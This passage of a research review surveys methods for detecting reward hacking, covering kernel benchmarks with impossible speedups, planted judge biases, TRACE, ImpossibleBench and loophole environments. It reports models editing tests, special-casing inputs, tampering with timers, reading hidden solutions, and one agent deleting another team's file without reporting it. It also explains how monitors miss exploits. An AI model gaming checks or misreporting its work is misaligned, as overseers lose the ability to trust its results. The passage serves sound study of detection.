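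The features that count as abnormal also differ from one exploit to the next. The method flagged 22 features for padding, which respond to patterns such as restatement and unnecessary caveats, and 19 for excessive caution, which respond to patterns such as hedging and stock refusals. An engineer can reuse the procedure in a new setting but has to find the features again. According to Beigi and colleagues, that takes roughly 100 to 500 labelled exploits, so the method can't find a kind of exploit that nobody has seen. InfoRM requires human preferences and a specially trained reward model, but no labelled exploits.

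### Speeds that no hardware could reach

Some scores are suspicious even without normal scores to compare them with, because honest work could not have earned them. A well-known case involves GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors and do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write and speed up kernels, and reported that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code.

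Outsiders could not reproduce the gains. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found that the system was cheating the evaluation. The news report *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes Sakana's admission that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* records that Ha then told Nikkei Asia the real gains would be closer to 10% to 100%, or a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times.

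Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one way such an exploit can work. The kernel does nothing, and the evaluation reads its output from memory that still holds the correct answer. This takes almost no time, so the reported speedup is huge.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Sakana, describes tests of a new system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard collection of kernel-writing problems. Some kernels exploited flaws in the tasks and were scored as 50 to 120 times faster. Leaving out the flawed tasks cut the average speedup from 3.13 to 1.49 times. An average of 3.13 would not have looked impossible, so only the individual results looked abnormal.

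Physics gives a firmer test than surprise. A kernel has to move a certain amount of data and do a certain amount of arithmetic, and the processor has a top speed for each:

$$\text{time} \;\ge\; \max\!\left(\frac{\text{data to move}}{\text{peak memory speed}},\ \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak arithmetic speed}}\right).$$

Suppose a task must move 6 gigabytes on a processor that can move 3,000 gigabytes per second. No kernel that does the whole task can finish in under 2 milliseconds. If the existing code takes 20 milliseconds, the largest possible speedup is 10, and a reported speedup of 100 must be false. An engineer can reject that result without knowing how it was produced or what normal kernels score.

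Hari, Balaji and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA tried this test in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026). They had agents based on three language models write kernels for 59 KernelBench problems. They flagged any kernel faster than the hardware limit, and had a language model review the code using a description of the work the task required. Most of the exploits they found did not exceed the limit. Some skipped one step of the calculation, for instance, which saved time but not enough to exceed it. Without the full set of checks, the average speedup would have looked up to 1.9 times as large.

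The exploits in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores kernels against hardware limits, suggest why many go unnoticed. Its runtime checks and a language-model review rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common exploit, found in 259 kernels, was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task required and then convert the result back. Such a kernel does run faster, but it can't exceed the hardware's limit for less precise arithmetic, which Hari and colleagues used as their limit. By contrast, 134 kernels tampered with the timing functions, which can make a kernel appear to run at any speed.

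For this reason, engineers now use impossible scores as one warning sign among several. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, METR, which tests AI systems, looks for abnormally high scores but also uses language-model judges and classifiers. *CANN Bench* (2026), which also measures kernels against hardware limits, awards credit only when the evaluator can validate the output and confirm that the submitted kernel did the timed work. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents again reported implausibly large speedups, this time with kernels that stored their first output and returned it on later runs.

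### When there is no limit to exceed

A hardware limit depends on an assumption about how much work a task requires. Suppose the task is to multiply two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices and add up the entries of the result. Following those steps literally takes a billion multiplications. A program can get the same answer with only 1,000 multiplications by using the column totals of the first matrix and the row totals of the second. It would beat a limit based on the literal method without cheating. Lange and colleagues nevertheless count the removal of redundant operations among the ways that language models exploit benchmarks, because the saving may depend on a quirk of the task. If a program beats the limit, it did less work than expected, but someone still has to decide whether that was allowed.

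Most evaluators have no such limit. A reward model's scores have no natural maximum. In CoastRunners, an engineer might work out the most points a boat could earn on a proper lap, but only by studying that game. The idea of an upper limit applies in every domain, but setting each limit requires knowledge of the domain.

Tests that record only a pass or a fail cannot produce an abnormal score. The pass rate fixes the entire distribution of scores. If 80% of attempts pass, and a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the scores have a mean of 0.8, a standard deviation of 0.4 and a skewness of −1.5. Replacing half of the honest passes with exploits would change none of these numbers. The same is true of the correctness checks for GPU kernels, where a stored answer passes just as a calculated one does. Those exploits looked abnormal only because the evaluator also measured time.

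## Language models graded by a judge with known biases

When scores look normal, anyone checking for exploits has to examine the work itself. This is often possible with written answers, because an exploit may leave a visible habit, such as a phrase that appears in every reply. But training also changes how a model writes when it isn't exploiting the judge, so a new habit doesn't prove exploitation.

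Many developers now use a language model to score open-ended answers against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "advises the patient to see a doctor". These judges usually have several biases at once, for example towards long answers or answers that praise themselves, and nobody knows exactly when a policy starts to exploit one of them. This makes it hard to tell whether a detector raised its alarm at the right time.

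Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by creating a test environment, CHERRL, in which they planted their own bias in the judge.

### A judge with a planted bias

In CHERRL, an ordinary judge scores each answer against the rubric from 0 to 1. A second judge checks only whether the answer contains a chosen feature. The proxy score is

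$$\text{proxy} = \text{clean} + 0.5\,b,$$

where the clean score comes from the ordinary judge and b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. An answer with a clean score of 0.6 gets 0.6 without the feature and 1.1 with it. The clean score serves as the true score. Both judges are the same 27-billion-parameter model with different instructions. The policy is Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, which the researchers trained with GRPO.

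They planted four biases:

- Lexical: the judge rewards particular words, such as "empower" or a closing that tells the user to "feel free" to ask more.
- Tone: it rewards good wishes and similar polite closings.
- Self-praise: it rewards remarks about how well the answer meets the user's needs.
- Format: it rewards a fixed structure in three parts.

They tried each bias on HealthBench, a dataset of medical questions, and VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions with constraints that a judge can check. In six of the eight runs, the proxy score kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell, much as the gold score did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The policy did not exploit the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that it produced those features too rarely to discover the bonus in the time available.

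### Dating the onset

The researchers use two quantities to date the onset of exploitation. The first is the average gap between the proxy and clean scores. Each bonus is worth 0.5, so a gap of 0.1 means that 20% of answers received it. The second is the share of answers with a proxy score of at least 0.99 in which fixed text-matching rules detect the feature. The onset is the first step at which both quantities, averaged over five steps, reach their thresholds.

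The reference onset is the most common of 12 dates, one for each pairing of a gap threshold (0.08, 0.10 or 0.12) with a feature threshold (15%, 20%, 25% or 30%). Using 12 pairings avoids relying on one choice of thresholds.

| Dataset | Bias | Reference onset (step) | Range over 12 threshold pairs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
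| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

This definition doesn't require the clean score to fall. A policy that learned to wish patients well while its medical advice also improved would still reach an onset. The 0.99 cutoff also favours answers with the feature, because they need a clean score of only 0.49 to qualify. The reference onset is therefore when a rewarded habit becomes common, which may not be when it starts to do harm.

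Tests after training suggest that the harm varied widely. On the HealthBench benchmark, training with an unbiased judge raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a biased judge raised it only to 44.4 with the lexical bias and 43.2 with the tone bias, and lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bias. By the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, with the starting model as the base policy, only the self-praise run would count as reward hacking on this benchmark, because only that run left the model worse than before training. The three biased runs on VerInstruct did more damage, lowering the model's score on a separate test of instruction following from 31.7 to between 23.7 and 27.3.

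### Why the policy found some biases sooner

Wang and colleagues explain the wide spread of onsets by how well each feature goes together with good work early in training. They measure this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, counting an answer as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. Suppose the policy writes 200 answers:

| | With self-praise | Without self-praise |
|---|---|---|
| Successful answers | 10 | 90 |
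| Failed answers | 20 | 80 |

The odds of self-praise are 10 to 90, or 0.11, in a successful answer and 20 to 80, or 0.25, in a failed one. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.44. A ratio of 1 would mean that self-praise was equally common in both kinds of answer.

In the experiments, low odds ratios were associated with late onsets, probably because the policy trains on the sum of the two scores. If answers with self-praise have clean scores 0.2 lower on average, the bonus of 0.5 gives them a net advantage of only 0.3, so training reinforces self-praise more slowly.

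The evidence for this is weak. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, and about 6% of random orderings would give a correlation at least that strong in either direction. The result also depends on the 60-step window. Over those steps, the ratio is 0.86 for format on VerInstruct and 0.91 for the lexical bias on HealthBench, which fits their onsets at steps 301 and 91. Over the first 30 steps, the ratios are 1.01 and 0.78, which would predict the opposite order. Onset also depends on the size of the bonus. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the lexical onset on HealthBench from step 133 to step 70.

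An odds ratio also doesn't measure how often the policy produces a feature. A phrase has a ratio of 1 whether it appears in 1% of both good and bad answers or in half of both. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give evidence that frequency matters. They studied flaws that already existed in language-model judges of mathematics, some of which accept a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Their policy almost never wrote such answers, so they fine-tuned it to produce 14 kinds of fake answer at chosen rates. They then multiplied how often the policy produced each kind by how often the judge accepted it.

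For example, if a policy writes 256 answers per step and 4% of them are fakes of one kind, which the judge accepts 60% of the time, that kind earns about six false rewards per step. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the kind with the highest expected number of false rewards. Choosing the kind with the highest acceptance rate would have given the correct prediction in only 6 of the 12. In CHERRL, the second judge is supposed to reward the feature every time, so if the same pattern holds there, the onset of exploitation should depend heavily on how often the policy produces the feature at the start. This would also explain the two runs without exploitation.

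The difficulty of the task made a large difference as well. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. When GRPO compares eight answers to a prompt, an accepted answer gets a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}},$$

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts 20% of answers, as on the hard problems, the weight is 1.9. If it accepts 64%, as on the easy ones, the weight is 0.7. The same flaw in the same judge may therefore cause trouble on one set of tasks and none on another.

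Chance also affects the onset. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained coding models repeatedly with identical settings and found that the onset varied substantially from run to run. Even the median onset of five runs differed by about 24% on average from the median of five others. CHERRL gives one onset for each combination of bias and dataset, so some of the differences in the first table may be due to chance.

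### Why one habit spread slowly

In five of the six runs, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset. The format bias on VerInstruct was the exception. To find out why, Wang and colleagues prompted the untrained policy directly for each feature 300 times. It produced the rewarded words in 100% of attempts, the rewarded tone in 99% and self-praise in 95%, but the three-part format in only 66%. They conclude that the small model had trouble producing this format, so it couldn't exploit the bias quickly even after discovering it.

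The results of changing the bonus support this explanation. With a bonus of 0.3, the lexical shortcut on HealthBench took 29 steps to grow from 20% to 60% of answers, and with a bonus of 0.5 it took 18. The format shortcut took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. If the size of the bonus had been limiting the format shortcut's growth, more than tripling it should have sped up that growth. But format was the only difficult feature in the experiment, so the evidence for this explanation comes from a single case.

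A monitor that looks for the kind of sudden change Pan and colleagues saw in traffic would probably have caught the other five habits but could have missed this one. Because this habit grew slowly, its measured onset also shifts by up to 142 steps depending on the thresholds.

### Finding the onset without seeing the bias

A developer with an ordinary judge would not have a separate clean score. The researchers therefore tested whether detectors could date the onset from the data such a developer would have: prompts, rubrics, the policy's answers, proxy scores and training steps.

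Their own detector is a language-model agent that can read answers from any step, run statistical checks, write programs and keep notes on its hypotheses. It usually starts by comparing answers from early and late in training. If it finds a suspicious habit, it measures how common the habit is at several steps in between, then narrows the search to the period when it spreads. In one search of the lexical run on HealthBench, it found the "feel free" closing, counted it across training and put the onset at step 91, the same step as the reference onset.

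The researchers compared this agent with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running on several models. Claude Code received the same files but not the specialised tools or search procedure. They also tested a fixed monitor, which reads three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judges each step separately.

The table gives each detector's error in steps, and a minus sign means the alarm came too early. The detection agent, the fixed monitor and the first version of Claude Code all use the model Qwen3.5-plus.

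| Run | Reference onset | Detection agent | Claude Code, Qwen | Claude Code, Opus | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | +7 | +23 | +22 | missed |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | −5 | +5 | +19 | missed |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | +16 | +104 | +35 | +53 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | +82 | +40 | −180 | −18 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | −6 | +14 | −10 | missed |
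| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | +4 | +12 | −8 | −146 |
| Total error | | 120 | 198 | 274 | 217 on three runs |

The detection agent had the smallest total error, and most of it came from the format run, where its answer was still within the range of plausible onsets. If we count only the distance outside each run's plausible range, its errors total 11 steps, compared with 80 for Claude Code on the same model. The specialised procedure seems to have helped, although the test covered only six runs.

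The fixed monitor missed all three HealthBench runs, even though it could read the policy's reasoning and answers. When it was also given the proxy scores, it missed the same number of runs and was no more accurate on the others. Over repeated trials on four of the runs, its estimates of the onset typically varied by about 160 steps, compared with about 8 for the detection agent.

A likely reason is that a friendly closing or a tidy list looks harmless in any one answer and becomes suspicious only when it spreads during training. But the comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the monitor read only 48 answers per run and used about a sixteenth as much text as the agent. A failed search from an early trial with a different model gives more direct evidence. The agent compared little more than the first and last checkpoints of the lexical run on VerInstruct. It correctly recognised the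 exploit, but without the steps in between it couldn't see when the habit had spread, and it put the onset at step 631, the end of the run, instead of step 116.

The habit was different in each run, so no fixed list of words would have worked for all six. The agent had to discover the relevant feature each time, and it sometimes described the feature wrongly while getting the date nearly right. One version dated self-praise on HealthBench to within a single step but called it a formatting exploit. This suggests that the procedure can work without a correct theory of the flaw, which is encouraging for a general method. But the tools search for patterns in text, so an engineer would have to replace them to apply the procedure to a robot's movements.

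The false-alarm rate is unknown because Wang and colleagues evaluated the detectors only on the six runs with exploitation. In those runs, Claude Code with the Opus model flagged the format run at step 121, 180 steps early, because the layout of the answers had changed. With the smaller Haiku model, it flagged exploitation on HealthBench 302 steps before self-praise began, citing longer answers. Either change could also occur in a healthy run and cause a false alarm. Wang and colleagues could have checked for this using the two runs without exploitation or the models trained with an unbiased judge.

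The clean score is a model's judgement, which raises the same concern as Gao and colleagues' gold model. Two of the researchers scored answers from 24 training steps by hand, and the clean score differed from theirs by 0.095 on average. The discrepancy matters for the claim that the answers stopped improving, but it doesn't affect the gap used to date the onset, because the clean score cancels out when it is subtracted from the proxy.

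### Errors that nobody planted

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found exploits that were less conspicuous than the one recognisable habit CHERRL's policy could use to earn its bonus. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong language model as the judge, and checked the results with a panel of three leading models. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria for which the judge had newly given credit and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed below 30% and did not trend upwards.

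The weak judge often gave full credit when an answer met only half of a criterion, or when it touched on the right topic without making the required claim. These errors became more frequent during training, but their relative frequencies barely changed. An agent that searches for a new phrase or layout would find much less here than in CHERRL.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign in the policy's probabilities. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and then compute how probable the same answers would be without the rubric. If the average log-probability per token is −1.2 with the rubric and −1.5 without it, the gap is −0.3, the second value minus the first. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them.

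This gap is an estimate of KL divergence with the sign reversed. It compares the model's writing with what the same model writes when it knows the criteria, so a shrinking gap means that the model is moving towards the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving partway through training, while the proxy score rose until the end or close to it.

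The gap can't show whether the rubric is a poor guide. On medical questions with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded answers for containing something, and about 9% for being correct or leaving something out.

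## Code and mathematics graded by automatic checks

In mathematics and programming, a computer can replace the judge by comparing an answer with the known solution or running a program on test cases, but these checks can also be exploited. A test suite tries only a few inputs. If a task asks for a function that tells whether a whole number is prime, and the tests try 2, 7, 9 and 10, a program that answers yes for 2 and 7 and no for everything else passes all four. An agent that can edit files might change the tests instead. A checker for mathematics usually looks only at the final answer, so it accepts the right number whether the model derived it or copied it.

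Most of these checks give a binary reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so training treats all passes alike. Suppose that in a group of eight programs, two honest ones and two exploits pass. The GRPO formula in the previous section gives all four a weight of 0.94, so training reinforces the exploits as strongly as the honest programs. A passing score also can't look abnormal, as the measured speed of a GPU kernel does when it is impossibly high. Researchers have therefore looked for other evidence, mostly by changing the conditions under which a model works.

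### How early the answer appears

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, start from the idea that exploiting a flaw usually takes less work than solving the task. Their method, TRACE, estimates how much of the reasoning a language model writes before answering was needed to earn its score. It cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records the average proxy score at each point. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut. For code, they took one program and usually used the share of tests it passed. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average proxy score against the share of reasoning kept.

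The table gives three invented examples, each with five answers per cut.

| Share of reasoning kept | Hard problem, honest | Hard problem, exploit | Easy problem, honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 25% | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRACE score | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

The area is the sum of the averages of each pair of neighbouring values, multiplied by the 0.25 between cuts. For the honest answer to the hard problem, this is 0.25 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.8), or about 0.33. The model needed most of its reasoning to reach that answer, whereas the exploiting model could answer almost immediately, without the rest of its reasoning.

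TRACE flags an answer if its score is above the average score of the same model before reinforcement learning. With a threshold of 0.4, it would flag the exploit and pass the honest answer to the hard problem, but it would also wrongly flag the honest answer to the easy one.

To test the method, the researchers planted two kinds of flaws. The first kind put the answer in the prompt. In mathematics, the correct answer appeared before the question, where it could pass for a problem number. In code, the prompt contained a solution and told the model not to use it, or to admit it if it did. The second kind was in the checker, which accepted any negative number as a mathematics answer and any program that contained a certain common keyword. The researchers then trained models on these tasks until those models earned more reward than models trained without the flaws.

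The exploits were labelled by changing the hint or the checker. If a model's answer became wrong when the prompt contained a wrong hint, the model had relied on the hint. If its answer failed under a repaired checker, the model had relied on the original checker's flaw. These labels are reliable, but only someone who already knows the flaw can produce them.

The competing detector was a larger language model that read the full reasoning and judged whether it showed exploitation. Wang and colleagues report that TRACE beat a 72-billion-parameter monitor by over 65% in mathematics and a 32-billion-parameter one by over 30% in code, in F-1 score. With the checker that accepted negative numbers, the monitor had almost nothing to notice, because the model reasoned normally and put a minus sign in front of its final answer. But when forced to answer early, the model already gave negative numbers.

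The same experiment tested two simpler signatures, the length of the written reasoning and the KL divergence from the starting model. Both changed similarly whether or not a model was learning to exploit a hint, while the TRACE score rose sharply only in the model that was learning to exploit it. This is direct evidence that KL divergence can't distinguish exploitation from ordinary learning, at least in this setting.

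In these comparisons, the exploits and the honest answers came from different models, so a detector could have succeeded by telling the models apart. The researchers also ran tests with a single 3-billion-parameter model, giving it some problems with the flaw and some without.

| Training and test | F-1, TRACE | F-1, text-reading monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, hints on every training problem | near 1.0 | near 0.7 |
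| Code, solutions on every training problem | 0.6 | below 0.1 |
| Mathematics, flaw on a quarter or half of the training problems | above 0.8 | lower |

TRACE scored highest in every comparison, but its score fell from nearly 1.0 on mathematics to 0.6 on code. In one of the partial tests, the hints also appeared only on mathematical olympiad problems. Solving such problems without the hints should take the most reasoning, which makes a shortcut easier to spot.

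Wang and colleagues also used the scores to look for unknown flaws. They split the answers into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished the groups, and it identified the planted hint. But they had already told the language model in the prompt that exploited problems typically have hints at the beginning. The experiment shows that the scores sorted the answers well, but it provides little evidence about whether the procedure would find a flaw nobody suspected.

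### When cheating is not the quick way

TRACE depends on exploitation taking less reasoning than honest work. The researchers made the hint harder to use by replacing a number such as 12 with a small calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3. The more steps the hint required, the longer the model took to learn to exploit it, though it eventually earned nearly full scores in every case. The text-reading monitor did well on the hints that took the most work and badly on the direct ones, because a model that has to do a calculation tends to write it down. The two methods may therefore complement each other, with TRACE suited to exploits that take little reasoning and the monitor to those that take more.

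Some exploits take a lot of work. The coding agent in *SpecBench* wrote 2,900 lines of stored answers, though this may have been easier than finishing a compiler.

The assumption can also fail when honest work is quick. A model that can answer in one step, or that memorised the answer before training began, needs no written reasoning, so its TRACE score is close to 1 even without exploitation. A model may also keep checking an answer for several paragraphs after finding it, as in the easy problem above. Reinforcement learning can make this habit more common and so raise every score. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring the rise on problems known to have no flaw and adjusting the threshold. That would probably work, but it requires a set of such problems for each new domain.

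Multiple-choice questions cause a related problem. With four options, a model forced to answer before reasoning would be right a quarter of the time by guessing. The researchers found that models trained on such questions came to rely less on their written reasoning, probably because they were guessing from the options.

In one of the coding experiments, the smallest model learned to exploit the checker without writing any reasoning, so neither TRACE nor the monitor could be applied. Neither can be applied to the traffic policies or walking robots in earlier sections, for the same reason. TRACE would also miss cases if the starting model already exploited hints, because that model's average score sets the threshold. The researchers expect that if a developer penalised high TRACE scores during training, the model would learn to exploit the flaw only at the end of its reasoning, where TRACE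 would not detect it.

### Tasks with no honest solution

If a task has no honest solution, every pass is an exploit, so nobody has to interpret the model's reasoning to detect one. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built such tasks for *ImpossibleBench* from two standard collections of programming problems. One supplied 103 hard, self-contained problems, and the other 349 repairs to real software projects, where an agent has to work with many files.

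The researchers had a language model alter the tests so that they contradicted the written description of the task. One version changes a single expected result, so if the description implies that a function should return 4 for a certain input, the altered test requires 5. The other version keeps the original test and adds a contradictory one, so the function has to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. The researchers told agents to follow the description, to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and not to modify the tests. On the self-contained problems, agents could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed.

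To confirm that the tasks were impossible, the researchers ran the original human solution and an unchanged copy of the software against the altered tests. They discarded any task where either passed, which removed 8.8% of the software repairs in the first version and 3.4% in the second. They could not check the self-contained problems because these had no standard solutions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the software repairs with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the self-contained problems with one altered result, it passed only three of 103 (2.9%). With no check on the tasks, one or two badly altered tests could account for much of that 2.9%. The software repair rates are far too high for a few bad tests to explain.

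Even on the same tasks, under the same evaluator, agents' exploits didn't leave one common trace. Editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the Claude models' exploits on the contradictory software repairs. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 edited tests too, but they also redefined what it means for two values to be equal, counted how often a function had been called so that it could return different results, and wrote special cases for the exact inputs in the tests. A check for changes to test files would have caught most of Claude's exploits but missed many of GPT-5's.

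The rates also depended heavily on the instructions, as the table shows for tasks with contradictory tests.

| Model | Tasks | Change in conditions | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | self-contained | loose to strict instructions | up to 92% | 1% |
| o3 | self-contained | loose to strict instructions | over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | software repairs | loose to strict instructions | 66% | 54% |
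| Claude Opus 4.1 | software repairs | loose to strict instructions | 55% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | software repairs | agent may stop and ask for a human | 54% | 9% |
| o3 | software repairs | agent may stop and ask for a human | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instructions told the agent to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which can't both be done. A special case for one test might then be a clumsy attempt to obey rather than exploitation. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rates for GPT-5 and o3 stayed above 85% when the instructions no longer mentioned passing. But an impossible task is less informative when its instructions are unclear.

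Hiding the tests cut passes on the altered tasks to nearly zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Most of the remaining passes came from programs written to tolerate unexpected tests, and it is debatable whether those agents were cheating. Letting agents read but not change the tests preserved their honest performance and stopped the edits, but agents could still use the other three methods.

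An impossible task shows whether a model will exploit its evaluator when it has no honest way to succeed, but not whether a particular pass on an ordinary task was honest. Developers can mix impossible tasks in with ordinary ones and watch for passes, in programming and in other kinds of work. A web summary of a model card by Anthropic, titled *Reward Hacking*, gives exploitation rates for impossible coding problems and for impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its graphical interface. Claude Mythos Preview exploited 37.5% of the coding problems and 13.3% of the interface tasks. Instructions against exploitation lowered these rates to 20.0% and 3.8%. With similar instructions, the rate for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 45.0% to 37.5% on the coding problems but rose from 24.0% to 31.6% on the interface tasks.

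### Planted loopholes

Real tasks usually do have an honest solution, and models may behave differently when they could succeed honestly. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, kept the tasks solvable and added loopholes that report their own use. They wrapped 21 text-based games in a simulated file system, which the model could explore with ordinary commands. For every planted loophole h, the wrapper computes

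$$h(\text{observation}, \text{action}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the action uses the loophole} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A program can compute this exactly, so no person or language model needs to judge the model's behaviour. In single-player games, the researchers hid a file containing the solution, or put a bug in the game's code and let the model read that code. In two-player games, they left the opponent's instructions in a readable file, or provided a file whose contents the wrapper added to what the opponent saw.

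The experiment covered 12 models, with five runs of three consecutive games in each environment. A run counts as exploitation if the model used a loophole in any of its three games. The table gives the rates for five of the models and the average for all 12.

| Model | Hidden solution | Bug in the game | Opponent's instructions | Opponent's input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
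| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |
| All 12 models | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% | 17.2% |

Of the 12 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of exploiting bugs and the highest rate of tampering with the opponent's input. A test with only one of these two kinds of loophole would have ranked it either first or last. Some of the differences are due to chance, since the rates for bugs come from only 25 runs per model (five in each of five games), and Gemini's 8% is two runs. The gap between 0% and 60% in the column for the opponent's instructions is much too large to be due to chance.

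With five of the models, the researchers varied one condition at a time. Forbidding exploits lowered the exploit rates, but never to zero. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, and Claude and Gemini exploited the games slightly less under that pressure. In a test with ten consecutive word games, models often played several before first using the hidden solution, but then almost always used it again. If that pattern holds elsewhere, catching a single exploit in a long session would be enough to justify having a monitor check the rest.

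Harder games led to more exploitation, for example when a word game allowed fewer guesses. *ImpossibleBench* found the opposite: agents exploited the impossible version of a software repair more often when the original was easy. The two results are probably compatible. In the games, raising the difficulty made honest success less likely but left the hidden file just as easy to read. In the software repairs, honest success was impossible at every difficulty, and simpler tasks were easier to cheat on because the agent had less code to understand first. Exploitation seems to depend on how hard the exploit is compared with the honest solution. TRACE relies on the same comparison.

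These alarms are precise by construction, except that the wrapper flags any reading of the hidden solution. A model that opened the file while looking around and then ignored it would still count as an exploiter. The larger limitation is recall, because the wrapper can detect only the loopholes that the researchers planted. It would miss a model that found a real bug in one of the games.

The file system and hidden files are easy to reuse across games, but each bug has to be written for a specific game. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) later adapted the method to realistic coding and terminal tasks to study whether a warning about some exploits also prevents others it does not mention. Other benchmarks use shortcuts that are closer to those in ordinary work but harder to recognise automatically. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks where they could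 skip a verification step or infer the answer from information stored near the task.

### Current rates and what they do to an alarm

The security company Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), puts the rate at 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

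The tracker's scenarios cover more than tests and scores. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The tracker also counts tampering with the scorer and crossing forbidden boundaries. Because *ImpossibleBench* and the tracker differ in definition and design, GPT-5's 76% on the former can't be meaningfully compared with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% on the latter. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but some of the most capable models in the tracker have the lowest rates, which an inability to find exploits does not explain.

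Differences this large matter because a monitor's precision depends on how common exploits are. If a monitor catches 65% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, about 96% of its alarms would be correct at Gemini 3.8 Flash's exploit rate, but only about 9% at GPT-6.2 Astra's.

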